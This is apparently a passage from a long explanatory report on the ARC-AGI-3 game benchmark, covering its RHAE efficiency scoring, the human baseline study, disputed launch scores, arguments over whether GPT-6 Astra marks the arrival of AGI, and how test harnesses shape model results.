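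According to the technical report, the private games share few rules with the public ones and are much harder. But in its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as the harder set and expects models to score higher on the semi-private one. It does not explain the reversal, which also complicates its check for leaks. The foundation treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that models have become familiar with the hidden games. This check works if public scores start out higher, but a leak would widen the gap if semi-private scores were already higher.

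### From moves to a score

The foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It took the idea from a measure in robotics that credits a robot both for reaching its destination and for taking a short path. The calculation starts with each level that the AI finishes:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human baseline is the number of moves that a typical successful person needed. An unfinished level scores zero. The foundation then averages the level scores within each game, counting level 1 once, level 2 twice, and so on up to the last level, n:

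game score = (1 × level 1 score + 2 × level 2 score + … + n × level n score) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

A game's score also cannot exceed the combined weight of its finished levels divided by that of all its levels. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

Suppose an AI finishes the first three levels of a five-level game and gets stuck on the fourth.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
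|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.25 and the weights add up to 15, so the AI scores 15%. Without the squaring, levels 2 and 3 would each score 0.5, and the same play would earn a game score of 23%. If the foundation counted only the levels finished, however many moves they took, the same play would score 40% with these weights, or 60% if every level counted equally.

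A plain ratio would give half marks to an AI that takes twice as many moves as a person. The foundation thinks this is too generous to slow solutions, so it squares the ratio. It also gives later levels more weight because they require a fuller understanding of the game, while a player can sometimes get through a tutorial by chance. The foundation's examples also use five levels, although it requires every game to have at least six. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, an average of just over seven per game.

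#### The cut-off

Testing a leading model on all the games costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible. An AI that finishes a level on its last permitted move gets (1/5)², or 4%, for that level, and one that needed more moves would have scored less.

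This reasoning covers only the level on which the AI runs out of moves. Players have to finish each level to reach the next, so the AI also loses any chance to do better on later levels. Suppose the AI in the example would have solved level 4 in six times the human number of moves and then played level 5 as well as a person. The cut-off lowers its score by less than one percentage point on level 4 but by 33 points on level 5. An AI that slow would probably struggle with a harder level too, though it might not if it had finally understood the game.

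#### The 115% maximum

The maximum score on a level is 115%. The technical report's text gives this figure, but its printed formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives 1.15 as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, applies the limit after squaring, and *OPINE-World* (2026) reports that the level scores on official scorecards fit this rule. An AI therefore reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline.

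The maximum score per level determines how much good play on one level can make up for slow play on another. *Witness* (2026), which applies RHAE to a different set of puzzles, points out that good play can never make up for an unfinished level, because of the ceiling on the game score. In a five-level game, an AI that gets the maximum on the first four levels can take almost 20% more moves than the baseline on the last and still score 100% for the game. Under the printed formula, it could take 68% more.

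RHAE also barely distinguishes between players who are better than the baseline. *Tycho* (2026) reports two AI runs that both scored 100% on the public games, although one used 7,766 moves and the other 6,641. It also ranks such runs against the recorded human games to tell them apart.

RHAE is much simpler than Chollet's 2019 formula for intelligence. It uses the number of moves as a proxy for experience, but it doesn't account for what the player knew beforehand. An AI that had practised on a thousand similar games would get the same score as one that had practised on none if both took the same number of moves. The foundation relies on the games' design and secrecy to keep prior knowledge from mattering much.

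### The people behind the baseline

The foundation tested people at a centre in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions held several times a week. It recruited members of the public of varying ages, jobs and education levels, and did not select them for skill at puzzles. It told them which actions were available, but not that the games were for testing AI. Testers had one attempt at each game.

Published details of the study differ slightly. The technical report counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize gave the number as 458 when it released the human records in April. ARC Prize reported a base payment of about $130 in April and of $115 in September. Both times, it said testers also received $5 for each game they finished. Testers attempted about nine games in a session.

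If fewer than two testers finished every level of a game, the developers revised or dropped it. This rule guaranteed the human score of 100% that ARC Prize announced at launch, regardless of how well the average tester played.

Records for the public games show that individual players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten testers finished R11L, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35 and 2 of 12 finished SP80. More than half the players reached the end in only six of the 25 games. One game, LP85, accounts for 54 of the plays because it had been in use since the preview. Leaving it out raises the completion rate to 45%.

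A player who did not finish a game may still have learned most of it. In BP35, nine of the 14 players cleared at least seven of the nine levels, and four of those nine players got stuck on the last level. Players struggled earlier in KA59, where half of the ten cleared one level or none. Some testers may also have given up early. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9, and testers who moved on to another game had a new chance to earn $5.

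The payments to testers may have made the human baseline easier for AI to beat. A commenter on Hacker News who thought they had been one of the testers recalled that the instructions mentioned keeping the number of moves down, but that the bonus for each finished game encouraged speed instead. The commenter therefore expected that people had used more moves than necessary. The models' prompt did not encourage them to limit their moves either, since it gave winning as the only goal.

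### The launch scores

The foundation published different launch scores for the same four models within a month.

| Model | Leaderboard at launch | Technical report, revised 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 0.20% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2% | 0.40% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.50% |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | 0.0% | 0.10% |

The 0.26% in the launch post was probably GPT-5.4's score before rounding, since that model was in first place. On 14 April, between the two sets of scores, the foundation made the human baseline more lenient. This could explain why three of the models gained, but not why GPT-5.4 fell from first place to third, because a more lenient baseline never lowers the score for the same moves on the same games. The foundation may have run the model again or changed some of the games. Its policy is to report a single run instead of an average, so scores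 are likely to vary whenever it repeats a test.

The differences between the four models are so small that their order is almost no evidence of which was best at learning games. In a game with six levels, the tutorial carries 1/21 of the weight, so a model that finishes one more tutorial as efficiently as a person, out of 55 games, gains a little under 0.09 percentage points. GPT-5.4's fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is equivalent to about one tutorial. A commenter on Hacker News also noticed that GPT-5.4 led on the hidden games despite scoring zero on every public one.

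The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. Some critics blamed the plain test setup for scores this low, and others blamed the scoring.

### The dispute over the baseline

At launch, the human baseline for each level was the number of moves taken by the second-best of about ten people. The foundation left out the best player so that one exceptional performance would not set the standard, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Critics replied that the second-best of ten people is hardly ordinary. The foundation also chose the baseline separately for each level, so an AI had to match whichever people happened to do well on each one.

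In one widely shared estimate, discussed on Hacker News, a typical tester would score about 27%, assuming they solve 60% of the puzzles and take one and a half times as many moves as the second-best tester. The numbers were guesses, but they show how an AI that played like a typical tester could have scored far below 100%. Chollet replied that the baseline was well short of perfect play and that most people on the site would beat it.

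The squared penalty further lowered the score of anyone who took more moves than the baseline. Under the first version of the rules, a person who finished every game but took twice as many moves as the second-best tester on every level would have scored 25%.

The most damaging complaint was about the comparison in the launch post. The human figure is based on how many games people could finish, while the AI figure is an average of squared efficiencies. The Decoder warned that people and machines were not scored on the same scale. momom2, a pseudonymous forum writer, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. Using the published graphs and some help from Claude, momom2 estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

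The human records support an estimate in that region. For five of the public games (AR25, FT09, KA59, R11L and VC33), the foundation listed the progress of all ten testers. By RHAE's weights, the average tester finished 67% of these games. Their average score could have been at most 67% even with no wasted moves, and many testers took more moves than the baseline. A chart that scored people and AI by the same formula would have shown the average person well below 100%.

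More lenient scoring would still have shown a very large gap between people and AI. The cut-off means that every finished level earns at least 4%, so the weighted share of levels a model finished cannot be more than 25 times its score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, so it finished at most about 11% of their levels by weight. Without the squaring, it would have scored at most about 2%. The human and AI figures are not exactly comparable because they come from different sets of games.

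#### The April change

On 14 April, less than three weeks after the launch, the foundation changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). It also issued new versions of 15 public games.

ARC Prize gave two reasons. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a strict baseline partly measured luck. Also, a tester who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not score 100%, because their results on the other levels could not make up for the slow one.

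The median includes only people who finished the level. If an even number finished, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle move counts. Suppose five people finish a level in 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 moves. The old baseline would be 20 moves and the new one 30, so an AI that takes 60 moves would score 25% instead of 11%.

The effect on the actual games was smaller. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) found that the total baseline for the 15 public games that changed rose by 11%, from 9,215 moves to 10,253. If an AI made the same moves as before, an 11% higher baseline would raise its level scores by about 24%, so a score of 0.3% would become less than 0.4%. Some of the increase may have come from changes to the games themselves, two of which got noticeably lower baselines. ARC Prize put the overall gain at 0.5 percentage points for both people and AI, though none of the four launch models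 gained that much on the semi-private games.

The revised technical report gives the median as the human baseline in its scoring section, but its section on human testing still gives the second-best player.

The April change had little effect on the games that people found hardest. When only two or three people finish a level, the median under the foundation's rule is still the second-best player. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers, so the baseline for their last levels, which carry the most weight, comes from the same player under both rules. With so few people, the baseline also depends heavily on who happened to be testing that day. momom2 similarly objected that the baseline might be close to perfect play in one game and far from it in another.

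Using only people who finish also makes the standard harder to interpret. Weaker players drop out as a game goes on, so the median on the last level comes from a more successful group than the median on the first. In KA59, the last level's median comes from the three people out of ten who got that far. An AI that matches the baseline on every level has done considerably better than the median person who started the game, since many players never reached the end.

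However, a score of 100% no longer quite means that an AI matches the median player's efficiency on every level, as ARC Prize said in April. Under the new maximum, an AI can be less efficient than the median player on some levels and make up the difference on others.

In September the foundation still gave its headline human result as 100% of the games solved, but gave no average human score to compare with the AI scores. On the day of the launch, a commenter on Hacker News had suggested calculating one by picking a human tester at random for each game and scoring their moves as if an AI had made them. Anyone can now do this for the public games, because the foundation has released the step-by-step human records. It has not published the human records for the semi-private games, on which it bases the official AI scores.

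## Those who say AGI is already here, and those who say no test can show it

In the week that the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI had already reached AGI. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's games under one test setup. Critics answered that no score on a set of games could show that AGI had arrived. The two sides were often arguing about different things, because AGI has several definitions and some of the best-known claims did not define it.

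### The claims of spring 2026

Huang was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had supplied his own definition of AGI. Fridman asked whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and whether this might happen within five to twenty years (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman had said a billion but not forever. When Fridman asked whether an AI system could run a company, Huang answered "Possible", as quoted by Lockwood. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

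Kahn points out that few AI researchers accept this definition. Almost no one has built a billion-dollar company, so nearly everyone would fail the test. Yet a system could pass it with one briefly popular app and be useless at everything else. Huang was also describing something AI might do, not something it had done. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that five months later Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, was still calling such a company "a hypothetical".

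The very low scores on ARC-AGI-3 that week did not contradict Huang's claim, because a company founder does not need to learn puzzle games in few moves.

Mark Gubrud, the physicist Semafor mentioned alongside Huang in April, coined the term AGI in 1997 as a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Semafor reported in a single clause that he thought AGI was already here, and gave no definition or evidence. Under his original definition, which Kahn quotes, an AGI would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire and reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

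The models of spring 2026 arguably met the part of Gubrud's definition about general knowledge. The last part is much harder to meet. People were still doing many jobs that no company could hand to a model, and the models could not finish games that ordinary people finished in minutes. Gubrud could reply that puzzle games are not the kind of operation he meant.

Inventing the term does not give him authority over its meaning either. His paper fell into obscurity, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the same phrase in the early 2000s for a book Ben Goertzel was working on. The term spread from there. Goertzel's definition included the ability to learn to solve problems that a system "didn't know about" when its makers created it, which is close to what Chollet tests.

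Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a more developed argument that AGI is here, dating its arrival to the first large language models. Musser explains his reasoning in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The early language models were barely articulate, but he considers them general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Their developers trained them only to predict the next word, but doing that well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. He therefore thinks that a machine that masters language gains a much broader capacity. He and Peter Norvig made this case in a 2023 essay.

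The obvious objection is that language and reasoning are separate in humans. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do maths and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation. That may be right, but his argument establishes generality only in a weak sense. By his account, a system that attempts anything is general even if it fails at most of it, so it is hard to see how a low score on any test could count against its generality.

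Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, rejects the conclusion for a reason similar to Chollet's. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and that it would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better.

A group at the University of California, San Diego also concluded that current language models already are AGI "by reasonable standards". According to an article by Erika Johnson, the group's four scholars came from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. While they were discussing the question, other researchers at the university ran a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell a person from a machine. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than the actual humans. This is impressive, but the Turing test has a poor record as a sign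 of general ability. Kahn recalls that in 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman officially passed a live Turing test competition despite having hardly any human cognitive skills.

### Brockman and the "AGI era"

Brockman's claim on 3 September was more hedged than the headlines. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might look back on Astra as the model that began it. Axios reports, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contracts. He said it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the account quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

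A week later, the AGI Society, which runs the field's long-standing research conference, began *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by pointing out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. That is true of the briefing, but Brockman had come closer to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He thought the real question was whether a system behaves as one would expect of a real AI, meaning one that can learn, including from its user, and adapt to what that user needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes on a scratchpad.

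Brockman's description is closer to Chollet's view than to the definition in OpenAI's own charter, which concerns paid work. The large difference from Chollet's view is that Brockman set no standard of efficiency. A system that adapts to its user after a thousand corrections would satisfy his description as well as one that needs two.

His main evidence was that Astra could operate a computer much as a person does. He said it could "zip through spreadsheets", fill out forms and navigate web pages, often at superhuman speed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he treated this ability as the possible start of the AGI era and thought AGI had come in bits and pieces. The ability matters for generality because most office software is built for people with a screen and a mouse. Developers had previously needed to write a special connector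 for each program that a model was to use. A model that can work any program through its ordinary interface can attempt far more kinds of work.

Brockman also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". But in the Stratechery interview he said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the games. If he was willing to count a model with that score, his case cannot have depended on the games.

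Bauschard (2026) notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that a claim about an era is hard to falsify. It depends on how institutions and markets change over the following years, so no measurement taken on launch day could confirm or refute it.

Three days later, Huang made the claim without hedging. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, congratulating OpenAI and adding that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more coming online next. He did not define AGI or mention the test he had accepted in March, a billion-dollar company. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre where OpenAI trained the model. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. None of this makes the claim false, as The Next Web says, but the post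 contained little to assess beyond the authority of Huang, whose company sells the chips.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, says that Astra met a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. That definition describes AI that is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which Forrester calls the first of four stages of AGI. Forrester deserves credit for fixing its definition in advance, but the definition is close to what most people mean by narrow AI.

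### Marcus and Altman

Within hours of the launch, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, gave a view he described as very tentative in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model pretty impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased by reports that it wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of how each game worked, since he had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds such models of the world. But he wrote that success on ARC-AGI was "not — despite the name of the task — proof of AGI". He said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and called this "THE key question".

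An ability is robust if it survives a change in conditions, but ARC-AGI-3 would not reveal whether a model's ability survives the loss of a clear signal of success. Marcus suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and would do best in fields where a computer can verify the answer. The games resemble those fields because every level has a definite winning state, and reaching it opens the next level, however little the player knows at the start. Someone deciding whether to restructure a company has no such signal and may not get one for years. A model could be excellent at working out hidden rules when success is unmistakable and much worse when it is not.

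Marcus does think some tests are useful, though. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on ten very different tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

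Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held a position that fits neither side well. On the Sources podcast, shortly before the launch, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. He also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it wouldn't matter. On the Big Technology Podcast, Windows Central reports, he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and turn to defining superintelligence. He suggested defining it as a system that could do a better job than any person as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory.

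If the term is as badly defined as Altman said, nobody can know that AGI has already arrived. His remarks are easier to reconcile if he meant that models had met some people's definitions but not others', and that the argument over definitions was no longer worth having. Earlier, in January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", which implies that the term had an accepted meaning, but at around the same time he told Bloomberg that it had become a very sloppy term.

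Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with Altman about the marketing. But he told Information Age that the term was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Whether puzzle games can stand for general intelligence

Walsh also argued against relying on the games. He said that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are a very specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

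Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, went further. Measuring something requires a stable account of what it is, which psychologists call a construct, and then a reason to think that the test scores reflect it. She thinks AGI lacks a stable account. The intuitive phrase "smarter than humans" leaves open which humans, smarter at what, in which environments, and with what tools and memory. A high score shows that a system is good at that benchmark, she said, but is not enough to put it in "a fundamentally different category of intelligence".

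Testers have a partial answer to this problem for humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain the pattern by a single underlying ability, the "g factor". If they are right, testers can learn something about a person's mind as a whole from a few puzzles. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan doubts this. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he argues that such tests reflect a culture's values and conditions at a particular time. Schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were beyond almost everyone a few centuries ago, but that does not make them more intelligent than the adults of the past, because people have since accumulated more knowledge and changed what they teach.

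Even if Lupyan is wrong about people, the pattern may not hold for machines. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, published a framework in March 2026 that describes the abilities of AI models as "jagged", meaning better than most people at some things and well below average at others. A jagged system may do very well on the games and badly on something that any person with the same score would find easy.

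OpenAI's published results for Astra allow a rough check. *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, among others.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 99.9% (62.7% under the plainer setup) |
| AutomationBench, professional tasks | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, computer use with partial credit | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
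| FrontierMath Tier 4, advanced mathematics | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, many tests combined | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.2 |

The models rank in the same order on the two tests of practical work as on the games. This slightly supports the view that the games measure something useful, though three models are far too few to establish a pattern. The models rank differently on the mathematics and the combined index. Between Sol and Astra, the score on the games rose about eightfold even under the plainer setup, while the index rose by 0.3 points.

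Critics can take that last comparison as evidence that the games measure something narrow, while Chollet could say it supports his old complaint that the other benchmarks miss a real difference between the two models. We can't tell from the numbers alone which reading is right. It would help to know whether models that do well on the games also learn other unfamiliar things quickly, such as a company's internal software or the rules of an invented legal system.

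Walsh's objection does not challenge the foundation's claim about the gap. His bet about the eight-year-old uses the same reasoning, since he would treat one easy thing that Astra cannot do as enough to show that it is not AGI. Johnson told Information Age that she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody could have judged in March that AGI was absent either. Her premise supports withholding judgement in both cases, so it counts against the foundation's "We do not yet have AGI" as much as against Brockman's welcome.

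The foundation's best answer is that it does have a definition of AGI. People may prefer another, but this one is specific enough for evidence to count against a system.

### Three definitions applied to one model

Three kinds of definition account for most of the serious disagreement.

| Definition | What a system must do | Standard of comparison | Does knowledge from training count in its favour? |
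|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI's charter, 2018) | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | People doing paid work | Yes |
| Ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) | Match or exceed human versatility and proficiency across ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | Yes |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet, 2019, and the foundation) | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | A person learning the same skill | No, the definition discounts it |

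#### The economic definition

Astra probably did not meet this definition, which OpenAI itself had written, in September 2026. OpenAI's launch material did not show that it had, and the evidence was weaker for this definition than for the others. The model more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench but still failed more than half of it. None of the work-related scores that OpenAI listed compared Astra with human workers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that GDPval, the company's own benchmark for economically valuable work, was missing.

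Johnson objects that this definition rests on a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and it leaves out things like care and ethical judgement. In practice, if AI made some kind of work very cheap, that work would count for less, and an unchanged model could move further from AGI because of its own success.

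Some people have tried using economic measures instead of judging individual tasks. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, at a time when OpenAI was losing money. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, prefers to look at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. Faster growth should raise them by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth, so investors who expected AI to transform the economy would already be driving them up. Halperin told Roytburg that rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but that Astra had added little. "We just absolutely have not achieved AGI," he said, "even though the models are astounding."

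Interest rates can show what investors expect, which is useful because investors lose money when they are wrong. But rates are a poor guide to what a model can do. If a system could do most paid work but companies took twenty years to adopt it, rates might hardly move.

#### The ability-profile definition

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues took their ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which Kahn calls the best-supported model of human cognition. They scored GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 57%. DeepMind's March 2026 framework also has ten parts, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, but requires a system to match the median adult in all ten.

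The choice between an average and a minimum matters a great deal for jagged systems. Suppose a model scores 100% in nine areas and 20% in the tenth, long-term memory. Its average is 92%, which sounds like AGI or close to it. Under a rule that requires every area to reach the human level, it would not qualify until its long-term memory reached that level too.

When Astra launched, nobody could say firmly whether it met this kind of definition. The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests and found evidence on several dimensions of intelligence, but no direct evaluation of others. The ARC-AGI-3 games provide evidence about reasoning and learning, but hardly any about understanding other people. An earlier DeepMind scheme uses levels instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI must beat the 50th percentile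 of skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and that the scheme's 2025 update placed AI one level lower, at "emerging".

#### The learning-efficiency definition

ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on this one, and the case for Astra is strongest here. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's announcement that it was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That parity is limited to the benchmark, whose games cover only one family of skills.

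Bach would also want to count everything the model had read before it played its first game, which the score ignores.

By Agüera y Arcas's standard, meanwhile, Astra's predecessors had been AGI for years, and the launch changed nothing except their level of skill.

### Where the two sides really disagree

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about whether the test was fair to the models, although this matters only to those who think learning unfamiliar games is evidence about AGI. Huang had no need to complain about the setup in March, but Brockman's position depends on it, because he thinks that how a system remembers things is a detail. On that view, a tester should let a model use whatever memory its maker has given it, and the 99.9% is the fair figure. Bauschard adds that people also rely on notebooks and calculators, and nobody considers them less intelligent for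 it. The opposing view is that using the same setup for every model shows what the model itself contributes, which makes 62.7% the more informative number.

There was much less disagreement that the rise in scores reflected a real advance, which both Marcus and the foundation accepted. They disagreed with Brockman about how far the advance extended beyond the games. Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote that there was not yet enough evidence for AGI. Bauschard reports that Knoop saw invention as the main remaining gap, because Astra could pursue goals in an unfamiliar world but had not shown that it could come up with new concepts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a severe test of this ability, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity.

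The deepest disagreement is over whether passing a test could ever be enough to show AGI. Johnson thinks it could not, at least until researchers agree on what they are measuring. Altman thinks the answer would not matter. Walsh rules out a single test but thinks a collection might be enough, and DeepMind and the Hendrycks group also use collections of tests. Marcus set a threshold of eight tasks out of ten. ARC-AGI-3 overlaps with only one of his tasks, playing a new video game, and commercial video games are much larger than BP35.

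## Whether low scores reflected the models or the test setup

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model the screen, carries out its moves and controls how much of the game's history it sees each turn. In the ARC Prize Foundation's own early tests, changing the harness raised one model's score on one game by 97 percentage points but made no difference on another. A score below 1% could therefore come from a model that cannot learn unfamiliar games, a harness that hinders it, or both.

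### What a harness does between moves

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes how a model's reply becomes a move. The model names one of the available actions and, if the action is a click, adds two coordinates from 0 to 63. The harness passes the move to the game and sends the model the new grid as text. If the reply doesn't follow the required structured format, the harness tries again.

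The model has no memory between these requests, so its only information about earlier moves is what the harness includes in the next message. Reasoning models write a long private train of thought and a short visible reply, and the launch harness kept only the reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

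A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds about 42 screens, and fewer if some moves set off animations. The human baselines for the 15 public games that the foundation revised in April average about 680 moves per game. On its 300th move, a model could access roughly the last 40 moves at best, plus anything it had kept copying from one reply to the next.

Suppose a model works out on move 10 that a certain key rotates a block. If it writes this in its visible reply, it can read the note on later moves and keep it available by repeating it. If this appears only in its hidden reasoning, the model has to work it out again on move 11.

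### The launch rule and the reason for it

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation said it would give every model on the official leaderboard the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt set the goal of winning and stated that the model's "entire reply will be carried to the next turn". The foundation described this as using no harness, meaning only the plain loop of screens and moves.

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted to avoid measuring the intelligence of whoever designed the harness. A researcher who knows the public games can write instructions that amount to a strategy, and even the choice of tools can give a model a hint. People were tested at the centre with no briefing and no tools, and the foundation held that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding" either. Chollet made the same point on launch day when he said that an AGI could make its own harness.

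The company Symbolica ran Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3 in its own harness. In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed Symbolica's claim that the harness was not specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

momom2, the forum writer who had criticised the scoring, thought the rule was like refusing to let models reason step by step on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation half agreed. Its technical report recalls that step-by-step reasoning began as outside software wrapped around GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into o1, and predicts that the best harness ideas will go the same way. It set up a second, unofficial leaderboard for them. The dispute is really about timing. The foundation would count an idea once it had become part of a general product, whereas momom2 would have counted it straight away.

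The foundation's reason justifies excluding help designed for the games, but not discarding a model's private reasoning after each move, which is also a design choice and has nothing to do with keeping out hints. Chollet knew that the choice of harness mattered. In February he wrote that frontier models "perform very poorly with a minimal harness", according to a post quoted in a Hacker News thread started by intenex.

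The plain prompt also affected some models more than others. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) disclosed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, had been replying with only an action and so had carried no notes forward. The foundation rewrote the prompt to tell models explicitly that they could pass information to their next turn. It did not re-test the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Those six were presumably the four launch models plus GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

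This can't fully explain the launch scores, because Anthropic's and xAI's models did include their reasoning in their replies and also scored below 1%.

### The Duke harness

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With Duke University's harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On BP35, the game with shifting gravity, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

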